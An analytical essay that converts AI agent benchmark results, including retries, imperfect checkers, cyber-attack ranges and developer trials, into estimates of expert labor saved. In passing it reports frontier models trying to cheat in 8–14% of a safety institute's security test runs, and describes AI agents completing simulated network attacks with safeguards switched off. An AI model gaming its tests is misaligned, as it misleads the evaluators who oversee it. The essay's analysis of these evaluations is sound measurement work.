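An agent that retries a task may see its earlier attempt, which could help it avoid the same mistake or lead it to repeat it. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that errors left in the agent's working context make later errors more likely. Its main real example is Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts, instead of the 98.6% expected if the attempts were independent. This is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because hard problems alone would produce the same pattern. In the same paper, USEagent started afresh each time and still rose from 33.2% to only 49.5% in five attempts, when independent attempts would have reached 87%.

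Retries help more when the agent gets good feedback. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to five retries on tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded 57.6% of the time without retries. Retries raised this to 64.5% when the agent learned only that an attempt had failed, and to 73.0% when it got specific feedback on what was wrong. Rewriting the instructions to make the requirements explicit raised the success rate to 68.1% without any retries.

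In that experiment, a language model wrote the feedback using the test's own scoring information. In ordinary work, a person who knows what the result should look like would often have to write it. The extra success would then require human time that pass@k doesn't measure.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI agents improve when they retry jobs with feedback from people. Three agents attempted 322 simple, well-defined jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Freelancers graded each submission against a list of 5 to 20 requirements and wrote comments, and the agent then tried again. The agents completed 18–23% of the failed jobs they retried, so each additional completed job took, on average, about four to six rounds of written feedback and regrading. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the three, went from completing 39.8% of the jobs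 to 51.2%.

Yi and colleagues proposed that success levels off below 100% however many attempts an agent makes, because some jobs need tools or information it lacks. They estimated this ceiling at 57%. The idea is plausible, and other tests support it because they included tasks that no model ever passed. But the 57% estimate deserves little weight because it comes from fitting three unknowns to three results from a single agent, which Yi and colleagues themselves call highly ill-conditioned. They applied the same ceiling to the other two agents. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about as often on their second attempts (19% and 18%) as on their first (20% each), which gives no sign of a ceiling, although the feedback may have hidden one. No agent retried without feedback, so its effect is unknown.

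### When the checker makes mistakes

Pass@k also assumes that the checker is always right. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every good output but also passes a share f of the bad ones. Good outputs make up a share p of all attempts, and wrongly accepted ones make up (1 − p)f. The precision of the accepted outputs is therefore

q = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 5%, good outputs make up 5% of attempts, and bad outputs that the checker accepts make up 4.75%. The precision is 51%, so about half of what the checker accepts is wrong.

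More retries do not raise the precision, because k does not appear in the formula. Ten attempts give a 64% chance that the checker accepts something, and 44 attempts give a 99% chance, but the accepted output is equally likely to be wrong in both cases. Only a better AI system or a better checker raises the precision, as the table shows.

| Success rate (p) | Checker passes 5% of bad outputs | 1% | 0.1% |
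|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A checker that is adequate for a good model can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the checker would have to pass fewer than 0.3% of its bad outputs for 95% of accepted outputs to be right.

Checkers also reject good outputs. If a checker never passes bad outputs, this only means more attempts. If it does pass some, rejecting good ones also lowers its precision. With p and f at 5%, a checker that rejected half of the good outputs would have a precision of only 34%. Such mistakes are common even in tests that people wrote to check programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. They also examined 122 problems from a set of programming contest problems and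 found that 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false passes. They had models write at least 200 programs for each short programming problem, used the problems' original tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false passes. As a result, many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

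They also calculated how many attempts were worth making if a correct program earned one point and a false pass lost several. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though computing was treated as free. When the penalty was high enough, it was better to make no attempts.

The limit was so low because the false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts, unlike in the formula. The models solved the easy problems quickly, so most of the remaining problems were hard, and a program that passed on a hard problem was more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, where half the tasks were impossible for GPT-5, a checker with a 5% false-pass rate has a precision of 93% on first attempts. With unlimited retries, the checker eventually accepts a wrong output for every impossible task, and its precision falls to 49%. *RetryRoute*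 likewise recommends trusting a late pass less than an early one.

### AI systems as checkers

Where no test suite exists, an AI model can check the work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had the model behind a customer-service agent judge the agent's finished work from the last few messages of the conversation. This checker rejected 83 of 137 invalid results and 16 of 92 correct ones. About 40% of all results were correct, compared with about 60% of those the checker accepted. The check cost less than one cent per conversation, but it came too late to undo a mistaken refund or cancellation.

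A second checker helps if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two independent checkers that each passed 5% of bad outputs would together pass 0.25%, raising the precision in the earlier example from 51% to 95%. If both checkers made exactly the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. The gain from a second AI checker will probably fall between these extremes, and an analyst should measure it on the task in question.

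An organization also cannot rely on an agent to report whether it has succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence is closer to their average success rate than older models' was. But stated confidence helps separate successful outputs from failed ones only if it is higher for the successes. Newer models improved on this measure in customer service but not noticeably in the general research tasks.

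An AI critic is more useful when the agent can act on its findings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of organizing checks with seven coding models. In the most successful arrangement, a separate model examined the agent's work, ran its own checks and reported problems for the agent to fix. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands, versions of this arrangement raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13–25% more. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised it by 3.9 to 6.6 points at almost no extra cost. The effect varied by model, and a few combinations did worse than the agent alone. Automatic graders confirmed the gains, and the corrections took no human time.

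### When a low success rate hardly matters

There is a strong case that these difficulties affect only some kinds of work. Even the flawed checker, with a precision of 51%, is useful if a person reviews what it accepts. With a success rate of 5%, a person reviewing every attempt would need an average of 20 reviews to find a good output. Reviewing only the outputs the checker accepts, they would need about two. At half an hour per review, the time falls from ten hours to about one.

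Even a 1% success rate may be good enough if the checker never passes a bad output, as with a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs. The system needs 100 attempts on average to succeed, and 459 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success. It can make many attempts at the same time, and nobody has to read the failed ones.

The computing can also be very cheap. In 2024, Brown and colleagues paid 0.72 cents per attempt for DeepSeek's model on SWE-bench Lite, or $3.30 for 459 attempts. Five attempts per problem with this model solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much stronger models at the time, and cost less than a third as much in total. For work of this kind, dividing the expert-hours by the average number of attempts would badly underestimate the labor saved.

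Someone still has to build the checker. If writing a reliable test takes 20 hours, that may be longer than doing a single task by hand, but it adds only six minutes per task if the test works for 200 similar tasks. Building a checker is therefore more worthwhile for large volumes of similar work than for one-off jobs.

The argument also requires that the system can do the task at all, that failed attempts do no harm, and that the program checks for what the user wants. Software that reproduces a crash can confirm thousands of bugs without human help. But a crash does not prove that an attacker could exploit the bug, so a person may still have to investigate each one.

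## Security tests of AI agents, converted into expert hours

Most security tests of AI agents have a nearly perfect automatic checker. In a *capture-the-flag* task, the agent has to break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters, the flag. A program then checks whether the agent submitted the right string. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many machines that the agent has to take over one after another. The designers divide the attack into steps, and software records how many the agent completes.

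Much of the public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a staff member says that one attraction of flag tasks is that they are easy to grade automatically. Because a program does the grading, the results include no human checking time. An estimate based on these tests can therefore account for failed attempts, but not for the time people would spend sorting true results from false ones. The grading is not quite flawless, since agents tried to get around the rules in 8–14% of AISI's runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*.

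### Time horizons for security tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to short, self-contained security tasks, such as working out how a program functions or breaking into a web application. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

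AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Under that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. One attempt at a 16-minute task was therefore worth about 13 minutes of expert time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. A one-hour horizon would grow to 2.8 hours in a year at the slower rate and to 5.9 hours at the faster one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and METR's software results give 4.2 months over a similar period.

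Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

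Six tasks are too few to show how reliable these models are on long work in general. A model that always succeeds on 61% of long tasks and always fails on the rest would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of solving all six tasks in a random sample.

### Success on the cyber ranges

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

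Success rates have since risen to 100% on a harder range. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off both models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

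At a success rate of 100%, no correction for failure is needed, and each attempt counts as the number of hours an expert would need. But twelve successes in twelve attempts do not establish perfect reliability, because a true success rate of 76% would still be within the usual 95% margin of error.

Models still fail many other tests. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), neither model completed the hardest range. An estimate therefore has to use a success rate for the specific model and kind of target.

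### One range result in expert-hours

The later Mythos Preview succeeds in 60% of its attempts at "The Last Ones", so it needs about 1.7 attempts (1/0.6) per success. AISI has published two estimates of the time a human expert would need, 14 hours and 20 hours. Using the lower estimate, each success replaces 14 expert-hours, and an average attempt replaces 8.4 (0.6 × 14).

| Model | Successes | Attempts per success | Expert-hours per attempt (14-hour estimate) | Expert-hours per attempt (20-hour estimate) |
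|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 12 |

Six successes in only ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83% for the success rate. The value of an attempt could therefore be anywhere from 4.4 to 11.6 hours with the lower estimate of human time, and from 6.3 to 16.6 hours with the higher one. The small sample creates more uncertainty here than the disagreement about human time.

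Whether to count hours per attempt or hours per success depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a person spends half an hour setting up each attempt at a task that would take an expert 14 hours. If failures do no harm, the person can restart the model until it succeeds. This takes 50 minutes of human time on average and saves 13.2 hours, or 94% of the gross estimate. If the first failure alerts the defenders and ends the operation, the person gets only one attempt per network, and the average saving is 7.9 hours, or 56%. For the first version of Mythos Preview, the saving is 88% with unlimited restarts and 26% with a single attempt.

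Mixing easy and hard tasks distorts many pass@k calculations, but that problem doesn't arise here because all ten attempts were at the same range. However, the 60% success rate applies only to this network. On another network, the model might succeed every time or never, and someone choosing a target would not know which.

The conversion counts failed attempts as zero hours, although many completed a large share of the steps. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. Since three attempts completed all 32, the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Converting those steps to hours proportionally would overstate the work done, because the later steps take longer. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced the range, the best run of an earlier model completed 22 steps, or 69%, but these corresponded to only about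 6 of the 14 expert-hours.

If every failure by Mythos Preview were worth 6 hours, an average attempt would be worth 8.4 hours instead of 4.2. Six hours is probably generous, and it assumes that someone uses the unfinished work. An AI system may be able to use it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on another model's progress, which saved time and money.

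### Fourteen hours or twenty

The paper that introduced "The Last Ones" gives the 14-hour estimate. AISI's report on Mythos Preview refers readers to that paper for details of the cyber range but gives 20 hours, without explaining the change. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also gives 20 hours. The 14-hour and 20-hour figures both describe a 32-step attack, so AISI more likely revised its estimate than lengthened the task. Neither estimate comes with a success rate for the human expert.

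Estimating the expert's time at 20 hours instead of 14 changes the conclusion of one early cost comparison. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated from the first result, 3 successes in 10 attempts, that one success would cost about $2,900–3,500 in model usage. An expert working for 14 hours at UK rates would cost $1,750–2,625, so Bowley concluded that the human was cheaper and more reliable. At 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500–3,800, about the same as the model.

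Bowley's figures imply a cost of about $870 per run, or $1,450 per success at the later version's 60% success rate, which is cheaper than the expert on either estimate. Bowley also assumed that the expert would succeed on the first try, although METR's professionals often failed at longer tasks.

Public capture-the-flag competitions provide human solving times, but the estimate of expert hours depends on which teams are counted. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measured a time horizon against the top 1% of teams in a competition that 8,129 teams had entered. Such teams finish quickly, so each solved task counts for fewer hours than it would against an average professional. The teams also had an average of 2.3 registered players. If two people work together on a task for an hour, they use two hours of labor, but the competition clock shows one.

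### More tokens, more successes

A token limit can lower the success rate, because an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure even if the agent was making progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined AISI's results on 71 flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit in the horizon study. Success rates for all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens.

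On "The Last Ones", three of the five models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. The paper that introduced the range found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get this gain.

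AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit in its horizon study so that it could compare models over time and still have some failures to measure. Someone who wants the job done has no reason to stop at that limit. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, less than an hour of an expert's time at Bowley's rates. An estimate of labor replaced should therefore use the success rate at the budget a real user would pay for, because the rate measured under a tight limit is closer to a minimum.

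With a larger budget, a model can also retry within what looks like a single attempt. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, on tests outside security, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Scores rose by 6 to 17 percentage points between the first submission and the best result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the gain was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not.

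In AISI's security tests, the agent also finds out when it has succeeded. This distorts the results less than it would on an exam, since an intruder can usually tell whether a password works or a file has opened. But the success rates apply to work where the agent gets a clear signal, and provide little evidence about tasks such as judging whether a suspicious piece of code is dangerous.

A user with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between one long run and several short ones. The closest comparison is on Terminal-Bench, because McFadyen and colleagues did not test this choice on security tasks. With a budget of 10 million tokens, ten short runs solved 72% of the tasks at least once, compared with 66% for one long run. With less than about 5 million tokens, one long run was better. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

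Newer models were also more consistent from run to run on the flag tasks they could solve, especially the hard ones. Rabanser and colleagues saw little such progress in other kinds of work, so retries may be losing importance faster in security than elsewhere.

### The Lyptus study and its reruns

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured security horizons independently of AISI. Its study extends earlier work by Peters, who found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes in mid-2025 but relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times. For the new study, ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens per task. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

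With ten million tokens, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to ten months of progress at the study's doubling rate. According to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, however, the researchers reran only the tasks that the model had failed. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens, while earlier successes still counted even if the model had been lucky.

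The fitted curve gives a rough idea of how much the second attempt could contribute. If the extra tokens had no effect, the two attempts were independent, and the slope β was 1, retrying alone would raise the measured horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours. A model with a 3.1-hour horizon would have a 29% chance of success on a 7.5-hour task, and two attempts at 29% each give a 50% chance of at least one success. With a flatter curve, at the edge of the range METR found for software, the horizon would rise to 9.7 hours.

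Real attempts are far from independent, so the true effect is probably much smaller. If a second run succeeded on 15% of the failed tasks at every task length, the horizon would rise only to 4.4 hours, and if the same tasks always failed, it would not rise at all.

There is also good evidence that extra tokens themselves help. The gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured came from letting the same run continue without restarting. When AISI removed the token limit for GPT-5.5, the model solved its remaining long task on every attempt, which would be unlikely if luck were the main explanation. Most of the increase in the Lyptus study may well be genuine, but the published comparison is not enough to determine how much.

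Rerunning the failures with the original two million tokens would separate the two effects. Running every task again with ten million would give an ordinary horizon for the larger budget. Peters had planned three to five runs per task for the new study, and repeated runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

The 10.5-hour figure is also longer than any human time listed for the study's seven task collections. The longest is 6.8 hours, so the researchers had to extend the curve to reach 50%. The 3.1-hour figure is a safer basis for an estimate because it is within the range of the tasks. At that length, each attempt replaces about 1.6 expert-hours.

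When security work has a reliable signal of success, counting a second attempt can still be reasonable, because a rerun costs money for computing but takes little human time. The result is then a time horizon for up to two attempts, and analysts should compare it only with the horizons of models that were also allowed two.

### From the test network to a real one

The two older AISI ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Their success rates therefore apply to cases where an attacker can retry freely. RAND recommends testing agents in environments with active defenders.

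Defenders could have a large effect. Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, reports that attackers succeeded every time on its ranges until it added AI defenders, which cut the success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the range or setup. For a 20-hour attack, this would reduce the value of an attempt from 20 expert-hours to between 0 and 11. The company has an interest in showing that defensive AI works, so others need to confirm the size of the effect. Zero Energy partly answers the objection, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded there against stronger controls and without a planted route.

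A range is also short compared with many real operations. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months. If an operation consisted of ten stages as hard as "The Last Ones", and the model had one attempt at each, with an independent 60% chance of success, it would complete all ten 0.6% of the time. But if it could retry each stage until it succeeded, it would need about 17 attempts in total, on average.

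Some features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI runs its agents with simple software, and says that better software and more tokens would raise success rates. McFadyen and colleagues also describe their methods as a lower limit on what models can achieve. These reservations mainly concern how often an agent succeeds. Even with better software and more tokens, the tests would not measure how much human checking the same agent would need outside them.

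Every flag task contains a flaw, and the agent can assume there is one to find. In ordinary software, an agent may spend hours on a program with no serious flaw, or report a flaw that does not exist, which a person then has to investigate. Flag tasks do not involve this wasted work, so even a 100% success rate on them does not measure what share of the vulnerabilities an agent reports in real software are real.

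In more realistic tests, people have to do some of the checking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an assessment in which OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to attack a web browser. Human experts validated the findings but could not suggest ideas. The model first succeeded after 29 hours, by chaining several previously unknown flaws. Investigators then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. A program that only tested whether the attack worked would have counted this attack as a success.

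## Experiments with people and records of real use

Researchers can time people working with and without AI to measure the human time that security tests leave out. The times with AI include prompting, waiting, checking and repairs, so the difference between the two comes close to net labor saved.

### Timing developers on their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial of this kind for METR. Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

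Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, compared with the 91 minutes the developers expected. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

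Screen recordings indicate that, with AI allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Without the review and cleanup, tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI if nothing else had changed. Removing the waiting as well would have left them 3–4% longer. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle slightly more often. An estimate that subtracted only review time would have missed the waiting, prompting and extra idle time.

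The trial also missed some human time, because other developers usually reviewed the finished work and their hours did not count.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. As with METR's maintainers and contractors, AI has less labor to save when the person is already fast.

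### What changed by 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, including agents that carry out a whole task. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

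METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

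Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose another developer submits nine two-hour tasks and saves 4% on them, so that they take 17.3 hours instead of 18. Adding one task of the kind the first developer described would bring the total to 19.3 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of about half. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

Other problems make the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR proposed, among other remedies, giving everyone the same task, and it did this in its later pilot study comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6.

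### Code that passes tests but needs repair

Part of the gap between test scores and working time comes from code that passes automatic tests but is not ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its *patches*, or proposed changes to the code, and judged that none was ready to add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation.

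The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a patch, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. These figures imply about 48 minutes for a patch that had failed. The tasks had originally taken people an average of 78 minutes, so even a failed attempt could save about half an hour. The GDPval formula instead assumes that the expert starts again after every failure.

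However, a patch that passed the tests saved only about 52 minutes of the task's full 78, and the average patch saved 36. The developer would still have to write the prompt and find out what was wrong, so the AI would save time only if those jobs took less than 36 minutes. METR calls the repair times very rough, and its staff, like GDPval's graders, had a finished human version for comparison.

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software problems similar to those in SWE-bench Lite. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have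 rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The tests therefore had a precision of about 50% as a check on finished work. They rarely rejected acceptable patches. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 problems.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon falls from about 50 minutes when the tests decide what counts as success to about 8 minutes when maintainers decide. With a β of 1, this lowers its success rate on a half-hour task from 62% to 21%, and the value of an attempt from 19 expert-minutes to 6. Both horizons are uncertain because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

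Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or because they broke other code. Many other rejections were for problems with style or the project's coding standards, which may take only minutes to fix. The acceptance rate is the right figure for work that will be used unedited, but the repair time is more informative when someone will finish the job. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would prevent many of the rejections. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025.

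### Security novices with chatbots, then agents

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges, and half of the participants had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack.

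On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Most of the effects on completion were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although these differences were not significant either. Participants had up to eight hours, and these figures leave out the time spent by those who failed. If ten people each worked for eight hours and two succeeded, each success would have taken 40 hours of labor. The speed figures could also understate the benefit of AI, since some slower participants may have finished only because they had it.

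The models' safeguards also took up people's time. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all AI users, had to follow up three or more times.

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

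With a chatbot, a person had to carry out the steps, so every failed attempt took hours of human work. An agent carries out the steps itself. If a person needs ten minutes to start and watch each attempt, they could run 48 attempts in the eight hours that one participant had. The challenges also had automatic checkers, so nobody had to read the failed attempts.

The comparison cannot separate the benefit of agents from the benefit of newer models, because RAND changed both. The trial also gives little basis for an estimate in expert-hours, because almost nobody finished the harder chains and there is therefore no reliable human completion time to credit to an agent that solves one.

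### Success in Anthropic's usage records

Usage records cover far more work than any trial, but nobody times the people or inspects most of the results. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) is the January edition of Anthropic's regular study of how people use Claude. It covers a million chat conversations and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025. The API is the service through which other companies' software calls Claude.

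A Claude model read each transcript, judged whether the task had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI. The researchers compared its judgments with a person's on a small set of transcripts. Its success ratings matched the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question than when it was asked a complicated one. The researchers describe the measures as accurate in direction but not exact. A transcript usually ends before anyone uses the result, so the model's judgments could not account for a program that crashed the next day or a report that a manager rejected.

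By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success declined more slowly, and the fitted line reached 50% only when extended beyond the data to about 19 hours.

The main reason for the difference is probably that people help more in chat. An API record contains one request and one answer, but a chat conversation can have many rounds in which the user breaks up the task, points out mistakes and asks again. If the fifth answer is right, the conversation can count as a success. The 19 hours therefore reflect what a person and Claude can do together, and crediting them all to Claude would ignore the person's work.

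Users also avoid requests they expect to fail, which raises the success rate on both services, and companies use the API for tasks they already think are suitable for automation. The models METR tests have to attempt every task in a fixed set, including those a sensible user would do without AI.

### Correcting the productivity estimate

Anthropic had earlier estimated that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over the next decade. Appel and colleagues got the same figure from the new data when they ignored failures. When they multiplied the time saved on each type of task by its success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using the chat data and 1.0 using the API data.

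This is a mild correction because the researchers measured time savings on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the logarithm of a speed-up by p is the same as raising the speed-up to the power p:

corrected speed-up = (time without AI / time with AI)^p

The average chat task would take a person an estimated 3.1 hours (186 minutes) alone and 15.4 minutes with Claude, a speed-up of about 12. At a success rate of 67%, the corrected speed-up is 12^0.67, or about 5.3. But if the person had to do every failed task by hand, the expected time would be 15.4 minutes plus 33% of 186 minutes, or 77 minutes, and the speed-up would be 2.4.

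If a person also spent 27% of the task's length checking the output, as GDPval's graders did, the expected time would rise to 127 minutes and the speed-up would fall to about 1.5. This may count some reading twice, because the 15.4 minutes include the time people spend working with Claude. These calculations cover one average task, so they do not show how far the national estimate would fall.

Appel and colleagues point out that their formula could describe a worker who uses AI only for the parts of a task at which it succeeds, so that nothing needs redoing. That worker would have to know in advance which parts those were. For other workers, the correction leaves out the work of redoing failed tasks, any checking or repair after the conversation ends, and the damage from unnoticed mistakes.

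In a separate calculation, the researchers accounted for *bottlenecks*, the parts of a job that AI does not speed up. The estimates fell to 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for the API when they assumed that workers could not easily substitute one task for another and also corrected for failures. Checking could easily become a bottleneck if AI produces work faster than people can read it.

Accounting for success rates and the time each task takes also changes which jobs look most exposed to AI. Counting tasks alone would wrongly rank microbiologists above data entry workers. People had used Claude for only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks, but one was entering data from documents, which takes up most of the working day and which Claude usually does well. Claude covered half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

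### Later records and coding agents

All these figures predate Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models would probably need a smaller correction for failure, but the later reports mostly cover other questions. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was 3 points among people doing the same kinds of task and 4 points after further adjustments. Users may learn to write better prompts and choose suitable tasks, but the gap may also exist because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

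In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of about 9,700 users, 86% of whom said that AI made their work faster. The report's main text gives no new success rate, but it does compare human involvement across products. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Estimates of human time should therefore take into account which AI product was used, even when the output is the same.

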